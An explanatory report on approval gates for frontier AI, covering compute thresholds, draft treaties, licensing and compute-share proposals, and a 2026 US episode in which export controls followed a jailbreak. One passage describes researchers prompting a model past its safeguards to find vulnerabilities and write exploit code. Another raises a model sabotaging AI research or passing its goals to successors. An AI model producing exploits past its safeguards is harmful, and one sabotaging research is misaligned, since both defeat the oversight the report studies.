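# Approval gates for frontier AI training runs and deployment changes, and whether they should cover informal changes

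## What an approval gate is and what can change in an AI system

An approval gate is a rule that forbids a company from taking a specified step until a named authority has agreed to it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials and approved it. In 2023, senators, researchers and some heads of AI companies began to call for similar gates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a gate could require approval before a large training run, a release, or a change to a model already in use.

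An approval gate can cover too few steps or too many. If it covers only what a company announces, such as a new named model, a developer can avoid the wait by training the old model further, keeping its name and saying nothing. If it covers every change, an office must approve each edit that engineers keep making to the instructions, filters and software connections around a working model, and it may never reach the few that matter. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, warns that loopholes can leave serious gaps and that overbroad rules can entrench a handful of large companies or halt progress for no good reason. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, note that some incident-reporting systems in other fields required too much reporting and risked making the useful reports hard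 to find.

Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If five companies each did two runs a year, they would file ten applications. If each company also changed a prompt, filter or tool every working day, and those changes needed approval too, they would file about 1,250 more.

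Changes to an AI system can be formal or informal. A formal change is one that a company announces or records as a decision, such as a scheduled training run. An informal change happens in the course of work without an announced or recorded decision, such as when someone edits a standing instruction or a team gives the model another round of training. A regulator can infer little about how much the model's abilities have changed from whether a change was formal or informal.

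### Approval, notice, disclosure and penalties

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI gates modelled on aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a rule that a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees on the strength of experiments that demonstrate its safety. If the regulator doesn't respond, the firm must keep waiting. American drug approval grew out of a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid sulfa drug after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

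A duty of notice is lighter because the company must tell the authority about a step but may take it without the authority's agreement. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set amount of training compute. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before continuing.

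Disclosure gives the public information, as a food label does by listing ingredients. Under the AI Act, the equivalent is a published summary of the content a developer used for training. Penalties after the fact leave a company free to act but punish it if it breaks a rule or causes harm, as with a speeding fine. Smith reports that people who favour licensing for frontier AI worry that some harms could be too severe for a system that responds only after they occur.

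### The stages of a model's life

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts text better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development.

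Post-training follows pre-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller body of chosen material, such as mathematics problems or examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same technical operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effects. This makes rules harder to draft, because nothing in the mathematics marks where training a model ends and adjusting it begins. The later stages are also too important for a regulator to treat as minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly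 from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, may begin well before release and without any technical event to mark it. The weights are essentially a computer file, so staff with access to the file and some chips can use the model. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, first among the five main difficulties for an approval system.

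The company releases the model by giving outsiders access through an app or a paid API, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later restrict or withdraw an app, but it cannot recall published weights.

After release, much of what changes is outside the model's weights. The system prompt is an instruction that the company places before every user's request. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate other software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a base model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once a developer gives it tools and a lasting memory. The company can also let the model compute for longer before it answers, or give more users access. The table gives an example pair of changes for each stage.

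| Stage or component | Formal change | Informal change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The company schedules a run for a named new model | Engineers let an experimental run continue because early results look good |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Managers sign off a training stage for an announced version | A team adds another round on fresh coding problems |
| Internal deployment | Management opens the model to all staff | One team lends its access to another |
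| Release | The company launches a model under a new name | Engineers put a later version behind the existing name |
| Prompts | The company adopts a new written policy on the model's behaviour | Someone edits a line of the system prompt after a complaint |
| Filters | The company announces a new safeguard | An engineer loosens a filter that blocks too many customers |
| Tools | The company launches a web-browsing feature | A developer connects one more database |
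| Compute per answer | The company sells a slower, more thorough mode | An engineer raises the default limit on reasoning length |
| User access | The company opens the service in a new country | Staff add customers to a trial one at a time |

A company could move most changes from the right-hand column to the left by recording a decision in its minutes, so the label alone is a poor test of coverage. The European Commission (2025) avoids one part of the problem in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It acknowledges that developers' work is repetitive and interlinked, which makes it hard to say where one model stops and another starts. It therefore treats everything the same developer does from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of one model's life. This settles which model a change belongs to, but not which changes deserve a regulator's attention.

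### How developers estimate training compute

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. For a standard language model the estimate needs only two quantities, the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from two passes through the model, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters and costs about twice as much, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

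6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is somewhat above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of its worked examples, an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second runs at half that rate. At that speed, the run above would take about 10 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for six weeks.

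Either method can mislead when its inputs are uncertain. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on one family of such models, notes that P then means the active parameters. If only a tenth of the 200 billion parameters were active, the estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴. The same report's hardware-based estimate for its large model was about 2.2 times higher with measured utilisation rates than with an assumed flat rate of 30%. The Commission asks for accuracy within 30%, so the choice of utilisation rate can change an estimate by more than the permitted error.

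Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. Generating text takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while a training update takes 6, according to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates the compute for a method that adds a second forward pass, through a reference copy of the model. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter per token, and the simple formula would miss two-fifths of it. Discarded attempts raise the total further. A developer that generates 50 attempts of similar length for each one it keeps uses about 100 FLOP per parameter for every kept token before the update starts.

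### Compute as a trigger

Compute appeals to regulators because it depends on physical hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share and hard to control, whereas large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and a few firms dominate the chip supply. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it.

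The second of those merits matters most for a gate before training. Dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists, and data on users or harm become available only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out this order of events. It means there are few alternatives to compute as the trigger for a first gate, despite its faults, though a gate at release can use better evidence.

Training-compute thresholds have considerable faults. Models for different media, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Bommasani and colleagues argue that compute also predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how people use it. They conclude that regulators should never rely on training compute alone, and that if regulators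 use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for cases that need a closer look. Ansari, writing 15 months later, reaches much the same view.

Using more compute to answer each query widens the gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on answers can typically substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. On that estimate, and within limits, a model trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP could match the one in the worked example while staying far below the European threshold. They caution that the exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it. The direction of the effect is less uncertain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and compute per answer have both become more important.

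Sources also disagree about how far anyone can check the number. Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to measure, report and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of confirming them. Both can be right if the hardware allows checks that those governments have not yet built.

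After release, an engineer can remove a filter, connect a new tool or double the time a model spends on each answer without adding to its training compute. An approval gate triggered only by training compute will miss all three of these informal changes.

### The comparison with wage and price controls

Governments have faced the problem of unannounced changes before, as with the American wage and price controls of the 1940s and 1971–74. Employers and sellers made a vast number of small decisions, many of them stood to gain from evading the rules, and the enforcement offices were small relative to the number of decisions they had to police. An employer who could not openly raise a wage might promote the worker on paper, much as an AI company might retrain an old model instead of launching a new one. The AI regulator's task is easier in one respect, because there are few frontier developers.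 It is harder in another, because any customer can read a price, but no such number exists for the risk that a change to a model brings. The biggest difference is in the remedies. A seller who has overcharged can refund the money, but a company that has trained a model without permission holds a file, and anyone who copies it is in practice as well placed as if they had trained the model themselves.

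## Requiring approval for training runs and compute use

A gate on computing power can apply to each training run or to everything a company does with its chips. If it applies to runs, the law sets a threshold in FLOP, and the developer must seek approval before any run above it. If it applies to compute use, the law sets conditions on how the company uses its whole stock of chips, or the shares that can go to different uses, and the company must comply whatever it is running. The choice matters most for small, unannounced experiments, which a threshold on runs leaves out but a rule about shares counts without requiring applications.

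### A draft treaty on training runs

The most fully drafted proposal for a gate on training runs is a treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would threaten human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, possibly for decades. They offer the treaty's articles as an illustration and call its numbers their best guesses.

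Article II of the treaty defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by calling a run an adjustment. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Editing a system prompt does not change the parameters, so it falls outside the definition. Article III creates a council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body to run the scheme. The head of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

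Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must send the technical body a report before the run starts, with the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or approval.

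The paper's commentary describes the middle band as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts both the article and the paper's summary of it. The article is the more specific text, and it clearly requires approval.

One clause covers changes engineers make along the way. The technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each one when making it. This spares the developer a new application for every adjustment, but it helps only with adjustments somebody foresaw.

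The ban would stop much of what companies already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the previous section's worked example is 18 times the limit. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, which Scher and colleagues chose so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The technical body can also exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the limit.

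The treaty would limit post-training separately because many large models would already exist when it took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using those models, but they can stop people from changing them substantially, because that still takes a lot of computing.

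However, Article IV applies each limit to a single run and has no rule for adding connected runs together. Twelve rounds of fine-tuning at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each would exceed 10²³ FLOP in total, yet none would need even a report. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, so it might catch a deliberate case, but a team that simply retrains its model every month isn't developing such a method.

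Inspectors would probably still notice the twelve rounds. Article V gives governments 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Articles VI and VII provide for tracking new chips and continuously checking how operators use them. Article IX adds interviews with researchers, Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 inspections a year at suspect sites in each country, and Article XI gives a government five days to explain itself when another raises a concern. The authorities would therefore know a lot about small runs but have no power under Article IV to refuse them.

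### Licences, caps and pre-approvals

Other proposals set higher thresholds and would let more of the industry keep operating. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences that an independent American agency would issue. A developer would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft first requires approval. A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence if its capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100s. It would then have to track its hardware and know who its customers are.

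ControlAI's application licence comes closest to covering informal changes. A company that builds a product on a licensed model must declare its purpose, and the licence also covers later modifications, particularly those that enhance the model's abilities. The agency would automatically approve a submission that closely resembles an existing licence and brings no significant upgrade. Companies would then not have to wait for approval of routine changes, but they would still have to file them, and the brief doesn't explain how to decide whether an upgrade is significant. ControlAI would also ban some conduct at any scale, including using AI systems to improve other AI systems, which, read literally, would forbid an engineer from using a coding model to fix a training script.

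Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes hard caps on compute in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Training a model could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is about 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Haydn Belfield gives for GPT-4 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

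Aguirre's method of counting closes the gap that the twelve rounds of fine-tuning exposed. Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the original model plus all the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. If the original took 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all later rounds together would have to fit into the remaining 5 × 10²⁵, however many there were and whatever the company called them. If the developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total also includes the large model's compute.

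The same rules exclude discarded trial models. A company could therefore run any number of failed experiments and learn from them without adding to the compute total of the model it keeps. The exemption makes the accounting manageable but leaves much exploratory research outside the cap.

Aguirre would regulate systems below his caps mostly by ability. Developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and get a safety plan approved before training a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. But this approval comes before training, when nobody can yet test the system's abilities. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a limit based on abilities, but they settled on compute for this reason.

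Aguirre also proposes a gate in the hardware. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. Because the chips would stop without it, this requirement would cover unannounced experiments as well as scheduled ones. But to protect privacy, the governor would receive only usage data, which would show how much a company was computing but little about why.

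Belfield would introduce approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually wait for a regulator's consent, as they already must for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He argues that this would add little work because a frontier run lasts months, costs a great deal and already goes through internal planning and checks. The argument is convincing for runs of that size, but it doesn't extend to a team that decides at short notice to train on another batch of coding problems.

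Belfield's threshold also moves in the opposite direction from MIRI's. It starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and rises over time, so that only a few of the largest systems need scrutiny. Scher and colleagues expect that the coalition may have to lower its threshold if methods improve. Belfield wants to keep the number of applicants small, while the MIRI team wants to hold AI ability at a fixed level. A single threshold cannot do both when companies are buying more chips and improving their algorithms.

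*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from several such proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), which has the same licensing thresholds as ControlAI's brief. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, with two labels corrected from the original texts. They label MIRI's middle band as monitoring, but the draft requires approval. They label Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a licence, but it triggers only registration and reporting. The bans shown for Al Ramiah and Miotti are taken from Koopmanschap and Barten.

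| Proposal | Banned | Needs approval or a licence | Needs a report, registration or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP | Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP; speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP; speeds above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; modifications that raise ability | None listed |
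| *Keep the Future Human* | Models above 10²⁷ FLOP in total; systems above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence; clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because their proposers want to stop AI development at different levels of capability. MIRI's team wants to stop below the 2025 frontier, while Aguirre wants to stop short of superintelligence and let companies keep developing weaker systems.

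### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. On that trend, a developer could match today's banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP with 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. Article IV would allow that smaller run without requiring the developer to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

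These figures are estimates from the record of past models, so they are the best-supported part of the argument. The replies are less well supported. MIRI's is to restrict the research itself. Article VIII covers work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it requires, and the technical body would decide which of that work to ban and which governments should monitor. Because the article sets no minimum size, it covers small experiments that the thresholds miss. A researcher who tests a promising training method on a few chips could break the treaty without coming near 10²² FLOP.

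Scher and colleagues support the ban with precedents from nuclear secrecy and an estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly keep track of the leading people in a group that small, but the estimate doesn't show that governments could hold back ideas that tens of thousands of others already understand. Scher and colleagues also concede that the ban would be controversial.

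Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the cap when algorithms improve. He admits that compute might in time become largely irrelevant, and regulators would then have to judge risk or ability directly. Lowering the cap also applies it to more companies and makes cheating easier. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

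### Shares of a company's compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify what form a slowdown should take.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published about a week later, in August, offers four ways to do it. The group had just released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The new proposals put domestic regulation first because the US government can act at home without other countries' agreement, although some of the options may need a vote in Congress. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it spent less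 than a week on them.

Its simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to answer outside customers' requests (inference), leaving none for training. Every experiment on the companies' chips would stop, whatever its size, so nobody would have to decide which ones mattered. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and keep looking for cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule under which training can resume.

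A longer-lasting option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. With 100,000 H100s, it would have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training new models, trying out ideas and using its own models for research. Its engineers could use those 5,000 chips for one big run or a thousand small ones without applying for approval. If another team began using an unreleased model for its research, that compute would come out of the same 5%.

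However, the shares don't limit any single run. At half their peak speed, 5,000 H100s perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A company could put all of that into one model, using nearly eight times the compute at which ControlAI's licensing threshold is set. The allowance also grows with the company, because 5% of a larger stock of chips is more compute. Controlling both large runs and many small ones would require a threshold as well as a share, though neither would do much about an edited prompt or a loosened filter.

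The share for customers has a loophole. A friendly outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, so that research compute would appear in the accounts as customer service. To try to close this loophole, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Outside auditors with wide access to the company's systems would check the accounts.

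Safety research poses a harder problem because much of it also makes models more capable. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project accepts that a regulator would struggle to separate the two, and proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research instead. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its products would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would only have to check that the work was public.

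A company that must publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments, which could make the results less useful. The group would allow some redactions and start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it to make models more capable. The share would rise towards 25% if the results were good. Alternatively, auditors could judge whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's products.

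All of this is reasoning about incentives, and the group wants a trial with a safety share of between 5% and 20% before anyone relies on it. The group forecast how much the shares would slow progress using its own model and the median assumptions of two team members. It assumed that useful knowledge leaking from safety research would double the effective share for capability research, from 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured that leakage under a publication rule.

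### An age limit on models used for AI research

Companies can use their newest model to help build the next one. This may speed up progress, and the AI Futures Project also worries that a model with goals of its own might sabotage the research or pass those goals to its successor. As an alternative to the shares, it suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then usually get a new model before the company's researchers could use it for AI development.

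The limit has no minimum threshold, so an engineer who asked last month's model to debug a single training script would break it. Auditors would find it hard to tell which requests count as AI research, but the group thinks they could learn with practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless the exemptions made the rule too easy to evade.

Repeated fine-tuning could defeat the limit. Suppose a company trains a year-old model for another week and keeps the name. If the nine months ran from the original training, the improved model could go straight into research. The nine months would therefore have to restart whenever the weights changed in a way that mattered, and somebody would have to decide which changes did.

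The group's modelling suggests that the age limit would allow faster progress than the shares while models are weaker, and slow progress more once they are stronger. That is an advantage if the greatest dangers come late. The limit also has little effect if AI doesn't speed up AI research very much, so people who doubt that it will might accept the limit more readily. Both points follow from the structure of the rule as well as from the modelling, so they are more reliable than any particular forecast of months gained.

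### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project regards compute and model age as proxies for risk. It considers limiting risk directly to be the ideal option, if a government could carry it out well. Outside assessors with the same level of access as an employee would estimate how likely each company's work was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would combine the estimates and require the company to keep its risk below a set limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

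The group derives the 1% from an example. It supposes that a race at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover by AI. With risk assessments in place, it supposes, the figure could fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. It then spreads that risk over time and among three leading companies. The arithmetic shows how permissive the ceiling is. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the total would be

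1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It presents its own inputs as an example, and none of them is based on a data set.

A ceiling on risk would cover more informal changes than a limit on compute. Assessors would look at the company's whole operation, so a new tool, a loosened filter or wider internal access would count by how much it raised the risk. A risk ceiling would also reward safety measures that a compute limit does not account for. If a safer training method needed ten times as much compute, a company could adopt it, and the lower risk would give the company more room under the ceiling.

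But the assessors must estimate next month's risk before anyone has thought of that month's informal changes. The AI Futures Project therefore expects companies to need plans for surprises, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules that make sure staff follow those plans. Companies would also press the assessors for favourable estimates. A hostile government could use the discretion in these estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if the same compute share applied to every company. So the group suggests that governments begin with simpler rules and work up to this one.

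It would begin strict pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think strict pacing would clearly be good already, while others expect an immediate start to be neutral or only slightly helpful. They agree that the government should run moderate trials now to get some practice before it needs to be strict.

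### If foreign rivals do not stop

A national approval gate restrains only the companies under its jurisdiction. Aguirre notes that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving, and he would reserve outright prohibitions for international agreements. The most common objection in the United States is that Chinese companies would use an American slowdown to take the lead.

Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries alone might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want worldwide enforcement, with a ban on selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Belfield likewise proposes that only countries with certified rules for frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

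AI Futures Project is more hopeful about the United States acting alone. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would stop the flow of new outputs and algorithms. Benchmark results give some basis for estimating the present lead, but the extra months depend on how much of China's progress comes from American work, which the group has estimated by judgement and not measured.

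The group also argues that racing might not preserve the lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a powerful model soon after it was built. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they might end up further ahead. That seems plausible, but a compute share or an age limit would not by itself make companies improve their security.

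The group also replies that China might choose to follow, and that the United States could speed up again if it were about to fall behind. It offers no evidence that China would follow. Being able to speed up again makes a domestic slowdown less risky, but it also limits the benefit to about a year by the group's own estimate, whereas an international agreement might provide years or even decades.

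During a longer agreement, countries could build up large stocks of chips that they were not using for AI research, then switch them all to training at once if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040: Plan A* responds to this danger with "mutually assured compute destruction", modeled on nuclear deterrence. A domestic gate has less need for such a threat because the group expects it to last for a much shorter time.

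## Requiring approval for release: the United States in 2026

The gates on training and compute described so far are proposals, but a gate on release began operating in the United States in June 2026. No statute created it, and the government has kept its criteria secret. Officials put it together over the summer from an executive order, a letter under export-control law and requests to individual companies.

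The move towards requiring approval began in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at hacking. Citing cybersecurity risks, Anthropic released it only in phases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Selected partners used it to find and fix software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House chief of staff soon took a softer line, according to Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much less demanding than the one Hassett had described.

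### An order that disclaims licensing

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users, called "trusted partners". The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the government's access may end well before the public gets the model.

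Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. On paper, then, a participating developer would give notice and access but would not need anyone's approval to release the model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or the criteria are narrow. The tests are narrow in that they measure cyber ability, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

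### The Fable and Mythos directive

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users'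 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick didn't explain in the letter what the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the details. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

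Anthropic's tests indicated that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran them on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Speaking for the government, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked about the analysis, he pointed to another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't reconcile the two accounts without seeing the government's evaluation.

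Accounts also differ on what happened before the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. According to The Decoder, the technology news site The Information reported that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans. If the second account is right, Anthropic lost its models even though it had done roughly what the June order calls for developers to do.

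The government lifted the controls in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". Axios saw the letter and reported it in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision, writing that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not name a standard that the model had failed in June and had since met.

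Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which Anthropic plans to reduce by refining it further. The government had withdrawn the model because its filter was weak, and cleared it after Anthropic strengthened the filter. It is unclear from Anthropic's account and the reported letters whether the company needs permission to loosen the filter.

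### Whether using a model is an export

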